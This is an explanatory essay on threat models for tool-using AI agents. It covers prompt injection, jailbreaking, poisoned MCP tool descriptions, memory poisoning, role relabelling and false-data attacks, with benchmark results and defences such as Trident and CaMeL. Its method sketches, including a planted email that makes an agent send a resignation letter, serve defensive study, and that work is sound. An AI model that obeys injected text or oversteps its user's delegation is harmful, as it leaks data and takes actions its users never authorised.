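# Threat models for tool-using AI agents: prompt injection, untrusted tool outputs, permission escalation, and the traces that let outsiders check safety claims

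## Tool-using agents and the parts of a threat model

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools. The model outputs a tool request, the surrounding software runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model, which then selects its next step. Companies use agents to write code, answer email and move data between business systems. These agents read material that strangers can write, such as web pages and incoming emails, and they act with their users' permissions. Security researchers who assess an agent start from a threat model, which states what needs protection and from whom, what the attacker can do and know, and which parts of the system are assumed to be trustworthy. A claim such as "the agent resisted 99% of attacks" means very little without a threat model.

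An AI office assistant at a company that sells to other businesses might have three tools: one reads an employee's mailbox, one looks up customer records, and one sends mail from the employee's address. In the morning, the employee types a request to deal with the customer mail that came in overnight.

### The loop and the harness

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent handles a request, and the office assistant would work the same way. The software first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the employee's request. It turns this text into tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the model continues the series. The model's output is either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request such as "fetch the unread messages". The model cannot access the mailbox itself, so the software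 runs the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. With the overnight mail now in its input, the model may output calls to look up a customer's record and then to send a reply. The loop ends when the model produces a message to the employee and no further call.

One request can set off hundreds of calls, and the prompt grows with each. Bolin notes that each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so an email the agent read at step two is normally still in the input at step forty. A stranger's text can therefore influence decisions long after the agent has moved on to something else. When the prompt gets too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version.

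The software around the model is usually called the harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines it by four elements that must all be present while the task runs: the loop, an interface to tools, some management of what enters and leaves the model's input, and control mechanisms such as limits and checks. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) separates two of these controls, sandboxing and permissions. A sandbox limits what the agent can do at all, and permissions determine which actions within those limits it may take without asking. Either can fail while the other holds, and coverage is often partial. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox applies only to the command-line tool that Codex itself supplies, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. A sandbox would do little good for the office assistant, because the damage would go out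 through the send-mail tool working as designed.

### One sequence of tokens, several levels of authority

Every message in the prompt carries a role, which records where it came from. In the format OpenAI (2025) published for its open-weight gpt-oss models, the software writes the whole conversation, including tool results, as a single series of tokens. Special marker tokens open and close each message, and a short header after the opening marker gives the role or, for a tool result, the name of the tool. A conventional database program can pass a customer's name as a parameter that the database will never execute, but this format has no separate channel for data. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness of agents to this lack of isolation, because inputs of very different trustworthiness sit in one context with only separators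 between them.

Providers package the roles differently. For instance, Anthropic's interface returns tool results as labelled blocks inside user messages, while one of OpenAI's gives them their own message type. In *When Context Gets Root*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) map four such interfaces onto one ordering, with tool content at the bottom, user messages above it, and system prompts and developer instructions on top. This ranking is called the instruction hierarchy. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) credits the idea to a 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues and says that when instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the more trusted source.

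OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives tool outputs no authority by default, rather than just a low rank. Its levels of authority run from root rules, which nobody can override, through system, developer and user messages to guidelines, which can be overridden. Tool outputs come below all of these, under the heading "No Authority", and the model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-level instruction has delegated authority to them.

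*IH-Benchmark* (2026) illustrates that exception with a system that requires its assistant to obey an authenticated permission checker. The assistant must follow the checker's decision even though it arrives as a tool output, but need not follow a document that merely claims to contain such a decision. A filter also cannot determine how the assistant should treat a tool output from its text alone. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that returns the same email in two contexts. The email is plain data in one, but in the other it implies a directive to share project details, which conflicts with a system prompt that forbids sharing them outside the organisation.

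The employee's request to "deal with" the overnight mail also delegates some decisions to the content of the mail, since a customer who asks for a copy of an invoice should presumably get it. *Trident* (2026), which presents a defence for agents whose next action depends on what they have just read, sorts requests by how much they delegate. A request to tell Jane that the user will be late leaves nothing to outside content, while a request to do whatever Jane's email says leaves everything to it. In the second case, no policy can always distinguish the user's intent from an attacker's.

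The hierarchy is also a trained behaviour, which makes it weaker than a barrier in the software. OpenAI states in the *Model Spec* that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. The training also helps only if each message has the correct role label. If the harness copies text from an email into a message with the user role, the model will give that text a user's authority. He et al. caused this kind of relabelling in all six coding harnesses they tested. Such relabelling is one form of permission escalation, in which an agent or someone steering it gains authority beyond what the user granted.

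### Where trusted and untrusted inputs meet

For the office assistant, the inputs sort out roughly as follows.

| Input | Who can write it | Role | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The company | System or developer | Trusted |
| The morning's request | The employee | User | Trusted |
| Message bodies and attachments | Anyone who has the address | Tool | Untrusted |
| Sender address | The mail server | Tool | Trusted if the server reports it honestly |
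| Record fields that staff fill in | Staff | Tool | Trusted if nobody else can write there |
| Record notes from web forms or old mail | Customers and strangers | Tool | Untrusted |

The last four rows have the same role but different levels of trust, so the harness cannot use the role label alone to identify which tool outputs may be unsafe. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about the inbox, which the agent is authorized to read but which is also a source of adversarial instructions.

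Trusted and untrusted text first mix in the prompt that the harness builds after the agent first looks at the mailbox. Until then, every word came from the company or the employee. Afterwards, each choice the model makes depends on both kinds of text, and the choice itself does not show which kind produced it. The two mix again in the arguments of the send-mail call, where the recipient or the body may come from something a stranger wrote. Search results are one less obvious place where they mix. *Trident* observes that the text of an email can change which email a search returns, so even when a sender address is recorded accurately, an attacker may have caused it to reach the agent.

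### The parts of a threat model

A threat model starts with assets and the properties worth protecting. Security engineers traditionally name confidentiality, integrity and availability. For the office assistant, confidentiality means that customer records reach only people entitled to them. Integrity means that the assistant sends the mail the employee wanted and no other. Availability means that the morning's mail gets handled. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of the attack surface of agents, adds accountability, since an attacker may also try to tamper with the logs that someone will later rely on.

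Research has covered these properties unevenly. Among 37 papers on prompt injection (text from a source without authority that makes an agent act as if instructed), Wang and colleagues count 30 on attacks against integrity, four on confidentiality and two on availability. These counts somewhat overstate the gap between integrity and confidentiality, because attackers usually steal data by making the agent take an action nobody asked for, which also breaks integrity.

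The attacker's goal is more specific than the asset. For example, obtaining one customer's phone number and obtaining the whole customer table both concern confidentiality, but a defence might stop only the second.

Access covers where the attacker can put things. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish between outsiders who talk to the agent directly, attackers who control content the agent will read, and attackers who compromise a component, work inside the company or take over a service the agent depends on. Knowledge covers what the attacker has learned about the model and its defences. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, nine of the 37 papers assume white-box access, meaning the attacker can see the model's internals, and the other 28 do not.

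A threat model has to treat some components as trusted, because no safety argument is possible if the attacker may have tampered with everything. The last part is the success criterion, which defines what must happen in a run for an evaluator to count the attack as successful. Evaluations often leave this criterion to the experimental section, though it can change the headline figure as much as the defence does.

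### Trident's threat model, clause by clause

*Trident* (November 2026) gives an unusually complete threat model. Its defence splits an agent across three language models. A planner chooses actions and never reads raw untrusted text, a second model reads that text but has no permissions, and a third writes the security policy using only trusted inputs. An ordinary program, the reference monitor, checks everything the three models produce.

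The access clause lets the attacker place any text in untrusted sources: email bodies, web pages, files and the free-text parts of any tool result. The attacker has no access to the model weights, system prompts, policies, tools or the monitor itself. The paper's main benchmark therefore plants each attack inside content that the agent must read to do its task. If the clause also let the attacker supply a tool that the company installs, the benchmark results would not be evidence about attacks made through that tool.

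The threat model assumes that the attacker knows the defence's design and can adapt the injected text to it. The attacker cannot see the models' inputs but can observe outward effects, such as an email arriving at an address the attacker controls. Testing with attacks adapted to the defence gave a higher success rate than testing with standard ones. With GPT-4.1 and every approval request granted, 4.1% of the benchmark's standard attacks succeeded. When the researchers used an automated search tuned against the defence, and attack styles aimed at its particular mechanisms, the strongest attack reached a success rate of 10.0%.

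The goal clause covers tool calls outside the permissions the user intended, including making the agent grant itself new permissions. It excludes harm that needs no tool call. For example, if a false email led the office assistant to report that a customer had cancelled an order, and the employee stopped the shipment, this would not count as a successful attack under *Trident*'s definition. The guarantees also cover integrity but not confidentiality, so they don't address what an agent reveals when it accepts a meeting invitation and the sender learns when its user is free. Someone mainly concerned about the customer records would need a different goal clause and new evidence that the system meets it.

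*Trident* trusts the user, the user's direct instructions, the tools, the metadata that tools declare reliable, and a root policy that an administrator writes in advance. It does not trust any of the language models to behave well. Dehghantanha and Homayoun instead trust the model weights and the system prompt, though they still want the model's output checked. They do not trust the user's input, so they would count an employee who deliberately misuses the assistant as an attacker. *Trident*'s experiments do not include such an attacker.

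Attack success is scored in two ways. The first assumes the user grants every approval request, which is the worst case for a defence that relies on asking. The second assumes the user rejects any request that shows the attacker's call. On the main benchmark, the same runs give 3.4% to 4.8%, depending on the model, under the first score and zero under the second. Real users fall somewhere in between, and probably not always close to the second case, because 148 of the 175 successes came from tasks in which the content determines what the agent should do and the attacker's call looks like another item on the list. The researchers deliberately chose older models because the newest ones resist the stock attacks and would have hidden the defence's contribution. The percentages are therefore better evidence about the defence than about any agent a company would deploy today.

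*Trident* also has a proof, and the clauses shape it too. The monitor counts, in bits, whatever the planner learns from untrusted text. A yes-or-no answer counts as one bit, and a choice among three vendors counts as log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the administrator allows β bits for answers and σ bits for signals of success or failure, an attacker who tries every possible variation of the text can cause at most 2^(β+σ) different courses of visible action. For example, a total of three bits would allow at most eight.

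The theorem, which the researchers checked by computer, holds the user's approval decisions fixed, so it does not cover an attacker who persuades the user to approve an action. The bound is also loose in practice, since typical runs used 19 to 26 bits on answers alone, and even a 19-bit budget allows over half a million courses of action. In the experiments the budgets were too large to stop anything, and *Trident* attributes the results to the sealing of untrusted text, the policy and the user's review.

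### Catalogues of threats

Many companies begin with a published list instead. The best known for agents comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that has long published lists of common software weaknesses. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) has ten entries, from ASI01 (agent goal hijack) to ASI10 (rogue agents), and gives a real incident for most of them. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. One entry covers self-replicating prompts, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify as a way for an attacker to keep access to a system.

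Such lists help people notice problems they have overlooked and give those problems shared names, but they don't specify what a test must show. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises ASI01 as malicious content that alters an agent's objectives or decision path and causes unintended actions. This leaves open who wrote the content, what they knew about the defences, and whether a human approved the action. The categories also overlap. An email that makes the office assistant mail out a customer record fits ASI01 and ASI02 (tool misuse) about equally well.

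To turn the entry into a threat model for the office assistant, someone has to choose the asset, the attacker, what is trusted and what counts as a successful attack. The asset might be the confidentiality of customer records. The attacker might be a stranger who can email the employee, knows which tools the assistant has and how its defences work, and sees only the replies. The company's instructions, the employee, the harness and the mail server's record of senders are trusted. The attack succeeds if any field from a customer's record is sent to an address that does not belong to that customer, even if the employee clicked "approve".

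## Prompt injection and how it differs from jailbreaking

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples of a weakness in OpenAI's early language model GPT-3. Goodside asked the model to translate text that contained an instruction, and GPT-3 followed that instruction instead of translating the text. The next day the software developer Simon Willison named the weakness prompt injection and compared it to SQL injection, an old attack on databases (Willison, 2022, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*). A careless program builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types part of a command can get the database to run it. Programs that used GPT-3 built their prompts similarly, by joining a developer's instruction to somebody else's text. Three days after Willison's post, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer messages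 about remote work, and users quickly took control of what it posted.

In these cases the person using the program also wrote the text. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) instead put instructions into material that a model would later retrieve for an innocent user, which they called indirect prompt injection. Their demonstrations worked against Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. For example, the chat sidebar in Microsoft's browser could read whatever page the user had open, and instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them.

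A prompt injection against an agent succeeds when text reaches the model from a source with no authority to give a particular instruction, and the agent acts as if someone with that authority had given it. The definition refers to a particular instruction because a source usually has authority to give some instructions but not others. For example, a customer may ask the office assistant for a copy of their own invoice, but not for anyone else's. If the assistant merely summarises an email full of hostile instructions, the injection was attempted but failed.

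Published definitions differ over whether the user can be the attacker. In Willison's original examples, the user can be. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* requires a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, which would exclude Goodside's examples.

### Jailbreaking and the kinds of injection

Jailbreaking means getting a model to break the safety rules its developer built into it. The attacker is normally the user. A user who talks a model into explaining how to make a drug wrongs the developer and anyone the drug later harms. In an indirect injection, the user is usually the victim, because the attacker exploits the user's authority over the agent to do something the user never asked for.

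Willison set out this distinction in March 2024, in his running series of posts *Prompt injection*, because people had started using the two terms interchangeably. He argued that the confusion has practical consequences. A company might buy a "prompt injection" detector that its maker trained on jailbreaks, which tend to ask for forbidden content. An email asking the office assistant to forward the latest sales figures contains nothing forbidden, so the detector would probably let it through.

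In a February 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues sort prompt injections by where they enter. In direct injection, the user types the text. In indirect injection, it arrives in outside material such as a web page or an email. In supply-chain injection, the attacker has planted it earlier, in the model's training data or in a collection of documents that the software searches before the model answers. Of the 37 attack papers in the survey, 17 concern direct injection and 20 indirect injection. The survey's text gives no separate total for supply-chain injection, and since the other two figures add up to 37, any papers on it must be counted in those groups.

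| Attack | Who writes the text | Authority the writer oversteps | Who is wronged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | The user | The model developer's | The model developer and anyone the output harms |
| Direct injection | The user | The application developer's | The company that runs the application |
| Indirect injection | A third party | The user's | The user and people whose data the user holds |
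| Supply-chain injection | Someone who can alter training data or stored documents | That of whoever built or runs the system | Potentially every user of the system |

The rows overlap in practice. Greshake and colleagues treat a poisoned document collection as another route for indirect injection, so a hostile note in the office assistant's customer records could go in either of the last two rows. Willison points out that many chat products also put some of their safety rules in a system prompt, so a user who overrides that prompt has carried out both a direct injection and a jailbreak. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology went further and put jailbreaking under direct prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* describes how its author gave up the institute's view after a public discussion that included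 Willison, Goodside and Greshake.

Greshake and colleagues also describe attackers who trick users into pasting hostile text into a chat themselves. The text arrives with the user role, although the user hasn't read it properly and doesn't endorse it. It has no more authority than the web page it came from, but the role label doesn't show this.

### Authority and wording

The same sentence can be a legitimate instruction from one person and an injection from another. The office assistant is doing its job if it sends the price list to a new address because the employee asked, but the same request in a stranger's email is an injection if the company doesn't give its price list to strangers. Some cases are harder because it is unclear how much authority the text has.

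Suppose a user tells a coding agent to set up a project by following its README, the file that explains how to install the software. Strangers wrote the file, but the user gave them some authority by telling the agent to follow it, so a line telling the agent to install a library is not an injection. A line telling it to send the user's passwords to an outside server is an injection, because hardly anyone who asks an agent to follow a README means to allow that.

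In many cases between these two, the user never specified how far the permission extends, so the agent has to guess. Wang and colleagues use the term "mis-authorization" for requests that give authority to an untrusted source, and they note that such requests can let an attacker's text through defences that trust whatever the user has authorised.

Conditional instructions in emails work in a similar way. A customer might ask the company to change the delivery address if the order has not shipped. The assistant has to look up the order before it knows what to do, and a stranger's text then determines what it does. This is ordinary customer service if the company lets customers redirect their own orders and the employee asked the assistant to deal with the mail. Someone could use the same conditional form to request the full customer list if the assistant can access it, but no customer is entitled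 to make that request.

A web page that only tries to persuade the agent is even harder to classify. Wang and colleagues mention research in which exaggerated praise for a product steers an AI search engine's recommendations, and they leave open whether this is prompt injection. Under the definition above, it generally isn't, because sellers are allowed to praise their products and a user who sends an agent shopping expects it to read sales pages. An agent that falls for the praise has judged badly, but nobody has usurped the user's authority. If the page claims, however politely, that the user has already approved the purchase, it is prompt injection, because the seller is pretending to speak for the user.

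### Attacks on live systems

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that real attacks have moved towards this kind of persuasion. Early on, an attacker could plant a plain command in a Wikipedia article, and models that visited the page would often obey. Newer models resist such commands better, and the most effective attacks OpenAI now sees resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away access or information.

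OpenAI's example is a 2025 email that outside researchers reported to the company. It reads like a routine follow-up between colleagues and lists ordinary office tasks, but it also falsely states that the assistant has permission to submit an employee's personal details to an outside system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about a new employee process. The false claim of permission makes this a clear injection, though most of the email would look harmless to anyone checking it for suspicious phrases.

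Some companies place a filter between the agent and the outside world to separate hostile inputs from normal ones. OpenAI reports that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind. To catch the email, a filter would have to recognize that its claim of permission was false, often without the information needed to check it.

The attacks that OpenAI sees against ChatGPT most often try to make the assistant send private information from a conversation to a third party. OpenAI says that most of the cases it knows about fail because the model refuses. This is better evidence of what attackers want than of how often they succeed, since the known cases exclude attacks that nobody noticed. OpenAI's March 2026 account supports a claim about how attacks have changed, but it doesn't show how common they are on the web, because it gives no estimate of how many live websites carry injections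 and its detailed example came by email.

### AgentPI and the tasks that most tests leave out

If authority depends on what the user has delegated, a fair test needs tasks in which the user delegates something. Wang and colleagues found no such tasks in the five earlier benchmarks they reviewed, so they built their own benchmark, AgentPI. They call a task context-dependent if the agent's action at one step depends on what it observed at the step before, so the user's request alone does not determine the plan. AgentPI has 200 test cases, ten for each combination of five kinds of task and four settings: banking, travel booking, office work and workplace chat.

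The researchers ran eight defences with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Four work on the text, for example by putting markers around outside content or paraphrasing it. The other four restrict or check what the agent does, and two of these, Progent and Melon, gave the clearest results.

| Task | Attack | Attack success with Progent or Melon |
|---|---|---|
| Check something, then call the tool the user named | Make the agent call a different tool | Near zero |
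| Copy an amount or account number into a tool call | Falsify the value | Still high |
| Follow an if-then rule from the user | Fake the fact that the rule depends on | Still high |
| Work something out, such as which client paid most | Assert a wrong answer | Still high |
| Follow instructions found in a particular place | Add commands beyond what the user meant | Near zero |

In the first and last rows, the attacker needs a tool call that the user never authorised, and a defence can block it by checking which calls the task permits. In the middle three rows, the attacker needs a kind of call that the user wanted. In one test case, the user asks the agent to transfer money only if the account holds more than $5,000. The attacker writes a false statement about the balance into a transaction's description, and the agent makes the transfer. A check on permitted calls doesn't block this, because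 the user did ask for a transfer under some circumstances.

It is debatable whether this last attack is prompt injection. The false description contains no instruction, and the agent followed the user's own rule on a false premise. Wang and colleagues count it as an injection in the benchmark, but they concede in an appendix that it doesn't fit the usual account of prompt injection, in which an agent treats data as commands. "False data" is a better name for the attack, and defences against it have to check where a value came from.

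AgentPI also shows how a benchmark can make a defence look better than it is. If the user's request spells out every step, a defence that stops the agent from using anything it reads to decide what to do next would block every attack and still let the agent finish every task. The same defence would block every attack on the office assistant, but the assistant couldn't answer customers because it would have to disregard what their mail says. Wang and colleagues judge that 34 of the 41 defences in their survey cannot handle context-dependent tasks.

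Progent has a milder version of the same problem. Attacks that switch the tool succeeded least often against it, but with no attack present its score for completing tasks fell below 0.3 on a scale from zero to one. It took only 79% as long as the undefended agent, which the researchers attribute to tasks that the defence cut short. Task Shield, which checks whether each action serves the user's task, took about three times as long as the undefended agent.

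Each kind of attack has only 40 test cases, so a measured success rate near 50% could easily be off by 15 percentage points in either direction. Results from a single small model are also little evidence of how often the same attacks would succeed against current agents. The point about test design is much more reliable, since it follows from which tasks a benchmark includes.

### Why a complete fix inside the model may not exist

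Four days after he named the problem, Willison (2022), in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat this. The fullest official statement of the pessimistic view came in December 2025 from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argues roughly as follows:

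1. A language model receives a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Nothing in this operation separates instructions from data.
2. Developers could cure SQL injection because a database engine does separate the two, and parameterised queries enforce the separation.
3. Training the model to rank instructions, marking the data and filtering the input all lay a distinction over a technology that has none of its own.
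4. There are endless ways to rephrase an attack, so blocking the known ones will not be enough.
5. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix of the kind that SQL injection has.

David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but on this view they can only limit how often a language model gets confused and how much damage results.

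The first premise is too strong if taken literally. Training can teach models to use the role markers in their input, so the important question is how well they use them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) tested this by examining models' internal states. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the tags for five different roles, then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to tell the roles apart. Because only the tags varied, the probe had only their effect to learn from. The researchers then used it to see which role the model internally assigned to other text. When a passage's style suggested one role and its tag another, the model assigned the role that matched the style, and injected text gained the privileges of the role it imitated.

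A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. In June 2026 Willison reported that the researchers had rewritten attack texts to look less like the role they imitated while keeping the same meaning. The attacks' average success rate dropped from 61% to 10%. The first premise therefore describes the models they studied reasonably well, but the experiment doesn't show what a differently built model could do.

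An early idea for getting around the second premise failed. In his first post, Willison wished for an interface with separate slots for instructions and data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already had a model with two such slots, and that injections still worked through the data slot. By April 2023 Willison thought this kind of solution was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures, because the text from both slots ends up in one sequence of tokens.

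Most of the disagreement concerns the third premise. Developers who train models on the instruction hierarchy can reply that the distinction is real even though the model learns it in training, and that it keeps getting better. Some evidence supports them. OpenAI credits safety training with stopping most of the failed attacks on ChatGPT, and the newest models resisted the stock attacks in *Trident*'s benchmark.

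OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company tries to find and fix its browser agent's weaknesses faster. It trains a second language model to write injections. A simulator runs the agent on each injection and returns the agent's actions and its private reasoning, which outside attackers never see. The attacking model uses this feedback to revise the injection and try again. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked. In one of these attacks, a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply.

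Each round makes the agent harder to fool, but the method can't show whether any successful attacks remain. OpenAI says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls that comparison misleading. At least one difference matters, because people vary in what they fall for, whereas a text that fools one copy of a model will probably fool many others. Willison argues that a security fix that works 99% of the time fails, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. Researchers who adapted their attacks to particular defences have broken many that looked nearly perfect in fixed tests.

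The premises support quite firmly the conclusion that nobody can currently guarantee that a model which learned the distinction from examples will never be fooled. They don't prove that every possible model can be fooled, since one might learn the distinction so well that nobody ever finds an exception. David C is also cautious, writing that there is a "good chance" that no proper fix will come. The README case adds a difficulty that better training on roles would not remove, because even a model that knew exactly who wrote every word would still have to guess how much authority the user meant to give the README.

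One objection is that even if all of this is true, the design of the system around an agent might still make it safe. A bank can employ cashiers who are sometimes deceived, as long as they can't empty the vault. David C agrees, and recommends limiting what the system can do with ordinary software controls rather than trying to keep hostile text away from the model. He passes on the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. OpenAI takes a related approach in ChatGPT. When the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, a separate check can block the transmission or show the user what would be sent and ask for confirmation. Other designs track where each piece of information came from and restrict what it may influence.

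Under Meta's "Rule of Two", which applies this thinking, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision. In his series, Willison welcomed the rule but objected that an agent with only the first and third can still do harm. Meta's Mick Ayzenberg replied that the second property covers every sensitive system, so an agent without it could change only things that don't matter much.

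The office assistant has all three properties, since it reads strangers' mail, looks up customer records and sends messages. If its privileges dropped to a stranger's level whenever it opened a stranger's email, it could no longer look up the order that the email asks about. The company could have the employee approve each reply, or let the assistant see only the sender's own record and write only to the address on file. Either would limit what an injection can do, but would make the assistant somewhat less convenient. A malicious email could still make the assistant give the employee a false summary of the morning's mail.

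## Untrusted tool outputs, with or without hidden instructions

A tool output can do harm even if it contains no instructions. It may contain false information that the agent acts on, or accurate private data that the agent later sends to the wrong person. A threat model that covers only prompt injection leaves out both.

The office assistant could face all three threats in one morning. A stranger emails it an instruction to send over the customer list, which is an injection. Someone uses a web form to add a false note to a customer's record saying that the customer has cancelled a standing order, and the assistant emails the warehouse to stop the shipment. A reseller asks what discount a large order would get, and the assistant looks up what a similar customer pays and quotes that customer's confidential terms, although the reseller did nothing wrong.

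A filter that looks for instructions might catch the stranger's email. It would let through the cancellation note, which reads exactly like a true cancellation, and the record with the confidential terms, which is accurate and which the assistant needs for other work. The software has to check who could have written the note. To prevent the leak, it also has to check who may read the terms and where the reply is going.

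AgentPI tested attacks that use false data, but every injection test in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) is an attempt to give the agent a different task. A monitor could catch all of these attempts and still miss the false cancellation.

### Where untrusted text enters

Most benchmarks plant hostile text in the content a tool returns, such as an email or a web page. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran 949 attacked tasks per model on MultiAgentDojo, a version of the AgentDojo benchmark in which several agents share the work. With no defence beyond the models' own training, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's zero may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark. A model can also have a low rate because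 it is bad at completing tasks in general. Attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but that model completed only 27.8% of ordinary tasks with no attack present, so it would probably have failed many of the attacker's tasks too.

A tool's description reaches the model before the agent calls the tool. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. When an agent connects to a server, the harness adds the server's tool descriptions to the prompt. Someone who runs a hostile server can write a description that changes how the agent uses other, legitimate tools. This works even if the agent never calls the hostile tool, so a list of the agent's calls may show only legitimate tools.

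In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of attack with 1,348 cases based on 45 real MCP servers. In each case, they put a poisoned tool description in the system prompt beside the legitimate ones, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded which call it made. Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini. The most effective type kept the call the user intended but changed one of its details, such as the recipient of an email. Every model refused fewer than 3% of the attacks.

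These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents, but one comparison in the same study is more useful. The researchers took attack texts that an older benchmark had planted in tool results and moved them into tool descriptions. Against a small Qwen3 model, these texts succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for texts written for tool descriptions. Results from one entry point are therefore little guide to another, and an evaluator has to test each separately.

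A hostile server also controls what its tools return and the code that runs when the agent calls them. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) demonstrates 12 categories of attack with working malicious servers. All the attacks were practical, and existing scanners gave too little protection.

An installed skill is a set of written instructions, often with scripts, that a user adds so the agent can do a recurring job. Filtering out instructions is useless here, because a skill consists of instructions the user wants the agent to follow. A company has to check who wrote the skill and whether anyone has changed it since the last review.

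Installed software can also take control of an agent without any hostile text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test by the firm Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Another browser extension could fake the user's click that starts one of the assistant's built-in tasks, making Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. An assessment that covered only the text entering the model would have missed this attack.

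Stored memory can delay the harm from a false tool output. Suppose the office assistant reads a false email today and notes that a customer wants invoices sent to a new address. Next month, it reads the note and mails an invoice to the attacker. An evaluator who scores each run separately would see no harm in the first run and no hostile email in the second. Constantin lists poisoned memory among four attacks on agents that separate research teams published within about ten days in July 2026. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a false memory item can cause an action without giving any support for it. An auditor would therefore need to know where the note came from as well as whether the agent used it.

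Agents that delegate work to other agents create another entry point. If the office assistant handed outgoing mail to a separate email agent, that agent would receive the request as a user message. Any sentence the assistant had copied into the request from a stranger's email would then carry the user role. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this kind of relabelling boundary laundering.

### Willison's three conditions

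Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent can access private data, it reads untrusted content, and it can communicate with the outside world. The third condition covers any tool that can make a web request, including one that loads an image, and even a link that the agent shows the user to click.

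Each tool may look harmless on its own, and its maker can't know what else the user will install. A single tool can also meet all three conditions. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code, and publish changes where outsiders could see them. Vendors have usually fixed such weaknesses in their own products by blocking the route by which data could leave, but Willison argues that they can't do this for users who combine tools themselves.

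Meta's Rule of Two covers false facts better than Willison's conditions do, because its last property includes making changes as well as sending information out. An agent that reads strangers' mail and updates the delivery schedule but cannot send anything out lacks one of Willison's conditions, yet a false cancellation could still make it stop a shipment. Meta's rule would require supervision of this agent if the schedule counts as a sensitive system.

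Both rules apply to whole agents or sessions. They are too coarse for the office assistant, which needs all three capabilities for most of its work. A finer approach tracks each piece of data and restricts only the actions that the data should not influence.

### How CaMeL controls the flow of information

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and uses them to decide where the data may go. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, applies this to agents. It builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023. In that design, a privileged language model can use tools but never receives untrusted text, while a quarantined model processes untrusted text but has no tools.

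*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a flaw that the DeepMind researchers found in the earlier design. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. A hostile line in the notes could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The privileged model would then send the document to that address without having seen the hostile line.

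Suppose the employee asks the office assistant to find the latest customer email and send its sender the invoice that it mentions. CaMeL would handle this roughly as follows:

1. The privileged model sees the request and the tool descriptions, but no mail. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts the invoice number, fetches the invoice and sends it to the email's sender.
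2. An interpreter runs the program. It gives the text of the email to the quarantined model, which returns an invoice number and cannot call any tools.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything it computes from that value inherits the labels. The invoice number is untrusted because it came from the email, and the invoice is private to one customer and the staff.
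4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. If the recipient may read the invoice, the call goes ahead. Otherwise the interpreter blocks it or asks the employee.

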